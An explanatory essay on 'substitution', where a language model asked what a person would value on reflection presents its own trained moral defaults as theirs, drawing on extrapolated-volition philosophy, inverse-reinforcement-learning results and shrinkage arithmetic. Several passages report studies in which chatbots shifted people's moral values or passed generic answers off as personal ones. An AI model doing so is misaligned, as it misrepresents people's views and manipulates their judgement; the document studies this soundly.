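# When a language model's own moral defaults replace what a person would value on reflection

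## What it means to extrapolate a person's values, and what substitution is

Extrapolating a person's values means estimating what they would value if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Moral philosophers have used such estimates to explain what is good for someone, and since the early 2000s some AI researchers have proposed them as a guide for machines that act on people's behalf. Users can now easily request an extrapolation from a large language model, the kind of system that generates text for chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They supply some of a person's writing and ask what that person would think about a question after long reflection. The model will usually produce a fluent answer, but it may present moral views it acquired in training as the person's own, a failure called substitution.

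Two invented people, Ana and Ben, show how substitution can happen. Ana is a Catholic hospice nurse who opposes abortion and the death penalty, eats no meat, and believes promises to the dead are as binding as promises to the living. Ben is a secular engineer who ranks property rights above most gains in welfare and distrusts impartial ethics, the family of views on which a stranger's interests count as much as a relative's. Suppose a man's will sets aside money for a family grave. His executor promised to carry out the will, but could instead spend the money on bed nets that protect children from malaria. What would Ana and Ben each think, on reflection, about overriding the will?

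A model might reply that Ana would still care about the dead man's wishes but would come to see that preventable deaths matter too, so she would settle on a simple grave, with the rest of the money going to nets. This reply sounds plausible, but it would sound just as plausible with Ben's name in it, even though the compromise breaks what Ana regards as a binding promise and takes what Ben probably regards as someone else's property. Either of them might still come to accept it. Ben might decide that the dead own nothing, or that saving children is one of the exceptions his own rule allows by saying "most". Ana and Ben might also agree that the will should stand but disagree once the heirs consent to buying nets, since consent could remove Ben's objection without removing Ana's.

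### Extrapolating one person's values

In the AI literature, the idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A respects Fred's decision but ignores his "volition", because Fred wanted the diamond and would have picked box B had he known. The full proposal starts from the single person but concerns humanity as a whole, and "coherent" refers to agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes.

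The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes extrapolation as working out what a person would want if they knew more about the facts and likely outcomes, considered more arguments and judged better which were valid, knew themselves better, and to some degree had more self-control. In the simplest case, a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. In a harder case, somebody wants revenge on a rival family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another person believes they are campaigning against green shoes out of goodness of heart, until a printout of their own emotions shows bitterness towards the people who wear them.

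The lemonade case is easy because a single fact changes. Ana's is harder because learning more about malaria would not show her how much a promise to the dead weighs. Yudkowsky offered three measures of this kind of difficulty, which he admitted were ad hoc. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He advised human helpers to stop where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky allowed a machine to go further, but when spread and muddle grew too large, it would leave the question pending and call a programmer rather than guess, whereas a chatbot usually just answers.

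He also wanted the extrapolation to follow the person's own wishes about how it should be done. Ana may count prayer and the teaching of her church as part of thinking well, while Ben may count neither. Extrapolating both people's values by imagining that they had studied secular moral philosophy would mean choosing for Ana what counts as thinking well.

Philosophers have developed a closely related idea in ideal-advisor accounts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, took an actual person, A, and imagined A+, the same person with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defects in his reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. For example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse, so he would want Lonnie to want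 clear fluids. Railton uses A+'s advice rather than A+'s own desires because those desires may not help A. A+ has no wish for more information, for instance, while A may badly need some. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, revisits his own version, in which the advisor is free of ignorance and error and has coherent desires. Smith had also claimed that everyone's desires would converge under such correction, but he now thinks his original defence of that claim failed. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that the advisor model is so closely tied to the actual agent's psychology that it can yield only reasons connected to that agent's motivation, so on that reading Ana's advisor is still recognisably Ana.

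None of this gives an outsider a way to find out what the advisor would recommend. Railton himself noted that giving a person all that knowledge may disturb the very psychology one hoped to measure. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, illustrates the problem with David, who is miserable abroad and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Whether a fully informed David would want him to go depends on whether music is good for David in itself, and Zhuang doubts that an observer could tell, even with every descriptive fact. This seems too strong for an observer who really has every fact, but a language model has only a few pages about Ana, and they will leave things out. There may not even be one answer to find. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people cannot forever try to approximate the self they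 would become, because they partly create that self by choosing.

### Where a model's defaults come from

A language model acquires its habits in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have it predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, whether a papal encyclical or a libertarian blog. Asked what Ana would conclude after years of thought, it produces the sort of text that tends to follow such questions, which is different from working through those years of thought.

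The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. Developers typically train the model on sample conversations, then have people or other AI systems rate its answers, and adjust the weights towards the answers that score well. If raters like even-handed replies to moral questions, the model gives more of them. Some developers also write down the character they want, as Anthropic does for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that teaching a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A habit of compromising, learned from users who wanted a balanced overview, could plausibly spread in the same way to answers about what Ana would decide.

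The model default is the answer a model gives when the prompt contains nothing about the person. Researchers can measure it by removing the personal information from a prompt, which leaves an empty profile. These defaults look fairly settled in recent systems. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares 150,000 model queries with 95,000 items of human data, using the World Values Survey (a large international poll) and Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and reports a stable core of values in advanced models. The answers still vary with context, so a default is better thought of as a cluster of likely answers than as a single answer.

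A profile is the information about a person that the model receives, such as survey answers, an interview or past writing. It most often goes in the prompt before the question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the person's own texts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it usually starts from a model that already has defaults.

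### Substitution and the kinds of generic answer

Substitution means presenting the model's own moral default as what a particular person would conclude on reflection. The model can mention details from Ana's profile, such as her faith and her dying patients, and still substitute by arriving at the compromise it would have offered anyone. The test is whether her commitments affected the conclusion. Arbital gives a similar example about helping someone whose pizza preferences are confused. One way to fail them is to serve your own favourite topping, green peppers, when they would prefer any of the others.

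A reply can also miss Ana's views by giving the human average, meaning the mean answer of many people to the same question. The public's view of wills and graves may differ considerably from the model's. Or the reply could give a group stereotype, the answer predicted from someone's demographic or political group regardless of what else is known about them. "Catholic nurse" predicts Ana's view of abortion fairly well but not her diet. "Secular engineer" might suggest a man who would buy the nets at once, nearly the opposite of Ben. Ana's view of promises to the dead is an idiosyncratic commitment, a value that could not be predicted from her group, her other views or the average person's views. The model default, the human average and the group stereotype are therefore all likely to miss it.

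Measurements can help distinguish these possibilities. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models and compared their answers with those of respondents from thirteen countries. The models received each question first with no personal information, then with a statement that the user came from a given country, then with an instruction to answer as someone from that country, and finally as a request to predict how such a person would answer. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the human answers) to 1 (the maximum distance), the models' default answers scored between 0.31 and 0.37. Some of that distance is unavoidable because one answer cannot match a population whose members disagree, but asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its distance from 0.343 to 0.270, so part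 of its gap was avoidable.

Telling GPT-5.4 where the user came from moved its answers by an average of 0.166 from the default, but brought them only 0.007 closer to the human answers. A model can therefore change its answers in response to a profile without getting much closer to the people the profile describes. Because the targets were whole countries, even a perfect score would have shown only that the model represented a group accurately.

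### Proposals that rely on extrapolation

Bioethicists have proposed building a personal moral advisor on this basis. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes iSAGE, a hypothetical system that would fine-tune a language model on material its user chooses: reflections on ethical topics, social media activity, answers to questionnaires, and perhaps records of behaviour. Some earlier designs applied values that users stated themselves. Giubilini and colleagues object that values shift, and that people often learn what they value by looking at what they have done. iSAGE would infer the user's values from the chosen material, give its reasons and its degree of confidence, and leave the user free to reject the result. The paper also mentions P4, a related proposal for predicting the treatment preferences of patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

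Giubilini and colleagues' sample answer starts from "the kind of person who made the choices that you have made so far", then considers which values such a person puts first and what they would therefore do. This wording is a little worrying because a kind of person is a group, and reasoning from kinds will work best for people who are typical of theirs. iSAGE might also forecast how a user's values will change. In one example, Alex cares deeply about family but takes a demanding job, and iSAGE detects that her conduct over the past year has put career ahead of family. A forecast that this will continue could be right about Alex's future and wrong about what she would endorse on reflection, because people's values can change without reflection. Giubilini and colleagues call the forecasting highly speculative and say that nobody had yet tested language models in this role. They also note the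 concern that such an advisor could override a person's authority over themselves and make its own predictions come true.

Everyday assistants already face smaller versions of this task. Anthropic tells Claude that acceptable forms of reliance on it are those "a person would endorse on reflection", so Claude has to judge, for instance, whether someone who asks for code would rather learn to write it. Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom to avoid imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals. This is a reasonable guard against eccentric advice, but Claude can't learn from shared wisdom what is particular to Ana.

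People debating what very powerful AI should aim at still discuss extrapolated volition, though often to argue for something different. *Position* (2026) objects that extrapolated volition requires solving the whole extrapolation problem first. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

### Why the person may not notice

Ana would have trouble noticing if the model substituted its own defaults for her values. The extrapolation describes what she would value if she had learned and thought more, so it could surprise her and still be correct. She also sees only her own answer. Comparing it with Ben's answer and the answer for an empty profile would reveal the substitution, but she has no reason to ask for either.

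A balanced answer has something for nearly everyone. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports a study of which values people see in social media posts, where participants agreed with a model trained on consensus ratings at least as much as they agreed with one another. A personalised version reached a correlation of 0.334 with individuals' ratings, 66% higher than the correlation between one person's ratings and another's, but the consensus prediction was still typically its most important input. Identifying values in a stranger's post is much easier than working out one's own, so the result applies only loosely here, but it suggests that a largely generic answer can pass for a personal one.

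Asking Ana whether the answer sounds right may not show whether it reflects her values, because the conversation itself may have moved her. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that discussing a dilemma with a model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards more personal concerns, even though the model's instructions forbade it to advocate values or recommend an action. The paper also cites earlier work on models that did take sides. People who wrote with a model that had a built-in slant later reported attitudes that leaned the same way, and a model's advice on moral dilemmas moved people's later judgements towards its position. So if Ana finds the compromise about the grave wise, she may have recognised her own considered view, or the model may just have persuaded her of its view.

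## Why a person's record does not settle what they would think on reflection

Even a model with no moral defaults would have trouble extrapolating Ana's values. Her record, however long, fits several accounts of what she cares about, and those accounts can imply different conclusions about what she would think on reflection. Choosing among them requires assumptions that are not in the record, so it matters whose assumptions the model uses.

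### Reading one choice as a value or as a mistake

Suppose a dying patient asked Ana to hand-deliver a letter to his estranged brother, and she promised she would. After he died, she spent two days of leave and $300 on the trip, although she could have posted the letter and given the money to charity. She may have gone because she believes she must keep a promise to the dead exactly as she made it. Or she may care mostly about helping the living, and guilt led her to give his request more weight than she would think right on a calmer day.

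Suppose Ana values posting the letter and donating the money at 5 points. She makes the trip if the value she places on keeping the promise, plus her guilt, exceeds 5. She would therefore go if she valued the promise at 8 and felt no guilt, or if she valued it at 2 and felt 6 points of guilt. An extrapolation should correct her mistakes, so it removes the guilt. The first Ana still goes (8 against 5), but the second posts the letter (2 against 5). Asked about the executor and the family grave, the first would probably uphold the will and the second would probably buy the bed nets.

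More evidence of the same sort doesn't help much. Watching Ana keep similar promises that are easier or harder to keep might establish that the total is about 8, but not how it divides. Waiting a year to see whether she still makes such trips helps only if guilt fades with time, or if her calm judgement is the one that counts. If she writes that she would do it again, she may be endorsing the choice or justifying it after the fact.

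### Why simplicity does not pick the right reading

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a general version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers what someone wants from what they do. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The algorithm is given all of π, which is far more than any archive could reveal about Ana.

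Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, choose the planner that outputs π whatever the rewards are. Ana's entire behaviour is therefore compatible with any values. Whatever a machine does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

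Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and found that some absurd explanations score very well. In one, Ana wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never errs. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option. Any explanation that fits must generate π, so none can be much simpler than π, and a short program can build each of these three from π. A realistic account needs extra detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper argues, but does not prove, that this makes the realistic account more complex than the absurd ones.

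Reversing the signs causes further trouble. Define the planner −p as the one that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so every sensible account of Ana has a counterpart that is about as simple, fits equally well and gives her the opposite values. The letter then has three readings:

| Reading | Keeping the promise | Posting and donating | How Ana chose | Her choice once corrected |
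|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 8 | 5 | Took the higher value | Make the trip |
| Guilt | 2 | 5 | Guilt added 6 to the promise | Post and donate |
| Reversed | −8 | −5 | Took the lower value | Post and donate |

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest code, but they would first have to know which account is sensible.

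Nobody would seriously adopt the reversed reading because, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain, people interpret each other using shared "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of these, so it is unlikely to decide that Ana secretly hates keeping her word. It could more easily go wrong in choosing between loyalty and guilt, which the shared assumptions don't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that any division of behaviour into values and errors also reflects the culture and personality of whoever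 makes it. Ana's trip will tend to look like loyalty to a reader who shares her faith and like guilt to one who thinks the dead have no claims.

Assuming a specific theory of how a person errs narrows down what they might value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several popular theories of behaviour, and how wrong each theory can be before the inference fails. But even a correct theory may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount the future as people often seem to, with the discount falling steeply at first and then levelling off. They showed that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their preferences to identify the best course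 of action for them.

### Choosing what reflection consists of

Even if the loyalty reading is correct and the extrapolator has that information, it still needs a standard for what Ana's reflection should involve. Ideal-advisor accounts usually require full information, including knowledge of what each possible life would be like to live. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this is unworkable. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he recalls an example about first kisses. An advisor who has already kissed many people can no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Wiping the advisor's memory between lives would avoid this problem, but judgements formed in different lives could conflict, and there would have to be some way to choose between them. An advisor who had lived both as a devout Catholic and as a committed atheist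 would face the same problem with Ana's question.

Connie Rosati criticised the same idea in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). According to Norlin's (1995) review, one part of her argument starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, summarises another part, which is that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them, such as being more forgiving than she is. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals can count among her motivations. That seems right, but someone still has to decide how far an ideal should override the desires it conflicts with.

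These objections have less force against modest extrapolations. Ana's advisor doesn't need to rank every life she might lead to judge one will, and a rough ranking with some ties would do. Sobel also came to defend idealisation against David Enoch, who had argued that it lacks a rationale. People repair a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. Enoch argued that if a person's desires create what is good for them, nothing corresponds to the correct time, so there is no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel's answer is that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't fully a desire for that thing. People who design a careful ice-cream tasting have the tasters cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours, and they can choose these steps without knowing which flavour ought to win.

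The answer works well for ice cream, but Ana could picture both outcomes for the will perfectly and still have to decide how much the promise matters. Joe Carlsmith makes the general point in *On the limits of idealized values* that if facts alone cannot determine what someone should want for its own sake, having all the facts will not resolve a conflict between two things they want. Any further requirement, such as a vivid imagination or a calm mood, adds a value judgement.

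### How one person can reach different stable views

Even if Ana hears every argument on both sides, the first one may shape how she takes the rest. If she starts with the case for bed nets, she may come to see the will as one consideration among several. If she starts with the wrongs that people do to those who can't object, she may see the nets as a good cause to fund with somebody else's money. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would regard reading it as brainwashing but, having read it, would regard it as an insight. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but we still wouldn't know which of the two views to believe.

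Her starting mood could matter in the same way. If Ana begins reflecting the week after a patient's funeral, she may give the dead more weight than if she begins after a month's holiday, and she could end up confident in her view either way. Philosophers tend to prefer reflection in a calm state, but Ana might say that she sees most clearly at a deathbed. She and the extrapolator could also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Even if both counted a more vivid imagination as one, somebody would have to choose whether she should vividly imagine a child with malaria or the man who trusted his executor.

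There is some evidence that guided reflection can change people in a direction someone else has chosen. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to ask people for the reasons behind their moral rating of an event, offer a comparison, add considerations that favoured one direction, and invite a minor adjustment. The chatbot could not openly tell anyone to raise or lower a rating. To participants, this probably felt much like thinking the matter through. According to the title, the changes lasted, so a view that persists after a conversation isn't necessarily one the person would have reached another way.

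Two of Yudkowsky's measures of how hard a wish is to extrapolate are "spread" and "muddle". Ana's extrapolated view has a wide spread if some plausible routes lead her to uphold the will and others lead her to buy the nets. Yudkowsky illustrates muddle with someone who wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. Ana's view would be muddled if she would feel that she had betrayed the dead man by buying the nets, but had failed the children by paying for the grave. Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can widen or narrow the spread. For example, it would narrow if someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

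The routes may also lead to many of the same conclusions. Few imaginable versions of Ana would let the executor keep the money, whatever they thought about the grave. Carlsmith allows that this partial agreement could guide someone even if their possible selves disagree about the rest.

### Three kinds of gap

Yudkowsky's definition of spread covers outcomes that are random, depend on unknown facts, or are too complicated to compute. A wide spread therefore doesn't show whether learning more about Ana would help, so an honest extrapolator needs to know what caused the spread.

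Some gaps are facts about Ana that nobody recorded. She may have told her sister years ago that a promise lapses when keeping it would cost a life. That would answer much of the question about the will, but it isn't in her profile. The extrapolator should name the missing fact, give a best guess and explain where the guess came from. A guess based on what other Catholic nurses tend to think describes those nurses, so the extrapolator should also say how the answer would change if Ana is unusual among them.

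Other gaps are questions Ana has never considered. She made all her own promises face to face, and she may never have asked herself whether an executor who barely knew the dead man owes him as much. If she hasn't, she has no hidden opinion for a better search to find. An extrapolator can still predict her response, perhaps accurately, but it should label the result a prediction of a new judgement and specify how the question would be put to her. For example, it could honestly report that "Ana would probably think the promise binds him too, if she first compared it with her own", but not that "Ana believes the promise binds him".

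The hardest gaps are questions with no determinate answer. Even with all the facts and unlimited fair discussion, Ana could end up on either side, depending on where she began. The extrapolator should then describe the possible conclusions, what leads to each and what they share. It should not report a 60% chance that her true view is to uphold the will, because she has no single true view to be uncertain about, and the 60% would only reflect how many routes lead to that conclusion. Yudkowsky similarly wanted the machine to keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself" in cases with several stable end points. He also thought a doubtful extrapolation should count more as a warning than as an instruction to act. That would favour leaving the dead man's money alone for now, which is uncomfortable if children go without nets during the delay.

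Arbital's pizza example shows how an extrapolator could still help in such a case. A person prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The extrapolator could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains the circle, the article suggests simpler help, such as letting them pick their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

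A language model can't easily tell which kind of gap it faces. It could simulate Ana's reflection many times, with the arguments in different orders, and compare the answers. But they might agree because the model's own default shapes every run, or differ because the model is unstable rather than Ana. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models make trade-offs between moral principles, then repeat them with the options in reverse order. The reversal changed the outcome in 26 of 30 sets, and in one of them Grok's top-ranked principle fell to second from last. People show order effects too, so some of this might be faithful to Ana, but the test doesn't connect the models' reversals to those of any particular person.

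Training a model to be more consistent doesn't solve this, because it can make the model's answer to Ana more repeatable without making it better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own scoring of its moral arguments. After training, reversing the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%. But when given the same conflict told from each side, the model still sided with both narrators 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training.

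### When filling a gap is legitimate

An extrapolator has to fill some gaps, so it needs a standard for filling them. A plausible one is that the person would accept the procedure used. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes the intuition behind this standard, that the criteria for judging how well someone's life goes should be that person's own. Ana could accept the procedure and still be surprised by its conclusion. She might agree that an extrapolator should reason from her past promises and her church's teaching, and then learn that these permit more exceptions than she had thought.

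The standard handles the clear cases well. Yudkowsky imagines a process that replaces Fred, his invented man who wants a diamond, with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves, and Fred would object to it. Ana would object to a procedure that resolved every doubt in favour of impartial welfare, and Ben, the engineer who distrusts impartial ethics, would object more strongly. Both would probably refuse if the model told them plainly that where it lacked information it used the answer it gives everyone. A third person might trust the model's moral judgement and agree to this. The model could then legitimately fill the gap with its default, provided it said so.

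The model needs to describe the procedure in enough detail for Ana to see what would replace the missing part of her record. Nearly anyone would accept "weigh all the relevant considerations carefully", but that description doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets. The standard may also be too permissive, because some people would accept a procedure that flatters them or ignores facts that count against their beliefs.

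That last worry leads to a regress when we ask whether Ana must accept the procedure now or after reflection. If her present opinion is final, she can't be wrong about how to reflect, although people plainly can be. She may also have conflicting opinions about it. If what counts is her opinion after reflection, the extrapolator needs a procedure for finding that opinion, and the same question arises about that procedure. Requiring only that the resulting person approve of the procedure doesn't help. As Carlsmith points out, someone could brainwash you into valuing paperclips above all else and into seeing the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding a check on each step creates more steps to check.

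Yudkowsky would answer that people have to start somewhere, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that the starting procedure only has to be good enough to improve itself. But he conceded that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different stable end points, so his answer explains how to begin but doesn't show that the choice of starting point is unimportant.

Another reply is to require that Ana accept the procedure both now, from a plain description, and after going through it and seeing where else she might have ended up. Brainwashing fails the first condition, and a procedure that depends on keeping her ignorant would often fail the second. Carlsmith doubts that any mixture of actual and idealised approval can avoid being arbitrary. This requirement is open to the same criticism, but it rules out many bad procedures. Where several procedures meet both conditions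 but give different answers, the extrapolator can treat the question as having no determinate answer.

Carlsmith responds by giving up the search for a final authority. Ana's possible selves are then advisers, and she has to decide which to trust. This seems the best reply for an extrapolator working on her behalf. The regress undermines any claim to have found her one true view, but the extrapolator can still make a more modest report that names its procedure, which she can then reject. Her present acceptance is the only kind anyone can obtain, so it makes sense to start there and let her revise it when she sees the results.

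People who ask a chatbot what someone would think on reflection rarely specify how that person would reflect. Unless the chatbot asks, it has to use whatever way of reflecting its training has made most likely.

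## How the model's defaults enter the answer

A model can be right to fall back on its training. Anyone who estimates a stranger's views from a few pages must combine them with an expectation of what people tend to think. Statisticians call this expectation a prior and its pull on the estimate shrinkage. A short formula shows when the pull is reasonable and when the model is substituting its own defaults for the person's views.

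### The arithmetic of shrinkage

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how far Ana would, on reflection, support overriding the will to buy bed nets. Before reading about her, the predictor expects a score of m, and it expects people's scores to vary around m with variance t². Her record points to a score of x, with error variance s². If the scores and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

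m + w(x − m), where w = t² / (t² + s²).

The weight w runs from 0, where her record has no effect on the estimate, to 1, where the estimate rests entirely on her record. Let m = 70, x = 20 and s = 15. If people are assumed to differ little (t = 10), w is 100/325, or about 0.31, and the estimate is 54.6. If they are assumed to differ a lot (t = 25), w is 625/850, or about 0.74, and the estimate is 33.2. Based on the same pages, Ana is predicted to be a mild supporter of the nets in the first case and a fairly firm opponent in the second.

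Shrinkage is sound when m, t and s match the facts. If the true scores of people like Ana average 70 with t = 10, then those whose records give a score of 20 will have true scores that average 54.6, because records that extreme are usually misleading. The estimate will still be wrong if Ana's true score is 20, but it should improve as evidence comes in. Four records with independent errors would cut s to 7.5 and lower the estimate to 38, even with the narrow prior.

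This can go wrong if the prior is centered on the model's view rather than people's views, if the prior is too narrow, or if the model ignores the evidence. To compare these faults, suppose that people's scores actually average 40, with t = 25, and that the model's default is 70.

| What the model does | Prior mean | t | Weight on Ana's record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound shrinkage | 40 | 25 | 0.74 | 25.3 |
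| Centres the prior on its default | 70 | 25 | 0.74 | 33.2 |
| Uses too narrow a prior | 40 | 10 | 0.31 | 33.8 |
| Does both | 70 | 10 | 0.31 | 54.6 |
| Ignores the evidence | 40 | 25 | 0 | 40.0 |

A misplaced prior and a narrow one produce almost the same answer here, so we need predictions for many people to tell them apart. If we plot the model's estimates against the scores that the records suggest, the slope of the line is w, and the two agree only at m. A flat line means that the evidence has no effect on the estimates, and a line that is too shallow suggests a narrow prior. If the slope is right but the estimates match the records at 70 instead of 40, the prior is in the wrong place. With a prior at 40, a model that ignored the evidence about Ana would still give her the human average. Only a misplaced prior brings in the model's own views, much as relatives who guess a patient's wishes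 may lean towards their own.

These faults can also occur separately in practice, so making a model's answers more varied does not guarantee that they match individual people better. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked whether models' predictions matched people's survey answers in their average, in their spread and person by person. The person-by-person check matters because shuffling the predictions among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged but assign the answers to the wrong people. In three of four datasets, the predictions for a typical question spread only about half to two-thirds as widely as the human answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread in one dataset, but the predictions then captured less of what was distinctive about each person.

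### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes how a language model behaves, but the model doesn't actually look up an average and a spread for each question. Its answers also fit the formula better in some settings than in others. In coin-flipping experiments, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often started with a skewed estimate of the coin's bias but then revised it roughly as the formula predicts. *BayesBench* (2026) had models estimate a coin's bias over 100 flips. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models frequently became overconfident and moved theirs towards 0 or 1.

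The model's prior can also disappear as it reads evidence. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief dropped to 0.51, whereas a calculation that included the earlier belief gave 0.74. So the default won't always outweigh a long profile, and a model might instead give too much weight to whatever the profile happens to contain.

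Reasoning helps with the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke the rules of probability when they revised their beliefs directly, but that recent models came close to the correct answers when they could reason at length and run code. In one test, the researchers asked models to classify invented proteins and supplied the prior. Nobody supplies a prior for Ana, and a model that calculates perfectly from m = 70 and t = 10 will still arrive at 54.6.

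### How post-training can narrow the prior

One common form of post-training maximises a reward, based on people's ratings, while penalising the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out what this does in the ideal case. Training multiplies the pretrained probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. (The probabilities then have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.)

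Suppose the pretrained model is as likely to advise keeping the promise about the grave as to advise a compromise, and raters score the compromise half a point higher. The compromise becomes about 2.7 (e) times as likely as keeping the promise with β = 2, and about 148 (e⁵) times as likely with β = 10. A mild preference among raters can thus make the model give nearly the same answer every time, even if a large minority of them preferred the other one.

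A strong default would matter less if the model could set it aside when a profile called for something else. Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of each of six such contrasts. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They were initially good at answering from the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, but became worse at it with further training.

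In most of these failures, the models also couldn't identify which action matched the other side, so they weren't simply refusing. A little extra training on identifying the matching action raised Llama's scores, both for identifying it and for following the instruction, from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its default. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can have firm views and still represent someone who disagrees. But the training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally train for many goals at once.

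*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. The more than 90 tasks included predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7, two of which involved predicting an individual's preferences among chatbot replies. On eight tests of general ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The tuned models could therefore still use examples, but they had more trouble when the examples called for an unusual answer.

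One task used individual responses to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 examples from the same person. The pretrained Gemma model chose the right answer 42.1% of the time and the tuned one 40.4%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.5 percentage points to 22.3. For Llama, the gap grew only from 1.2 to 2.4. Either a prior that is too narrow or too much weight on a few examples would produce overconfidence like Gemma's. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create "very strong priors", but they also list overtraining on tasks with a single right answer and on particular benchmarks as possible causes, and leave the question to later work.

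These models have only 8 to 14 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't fading with newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predicted the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their pretrained counterparts in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small.

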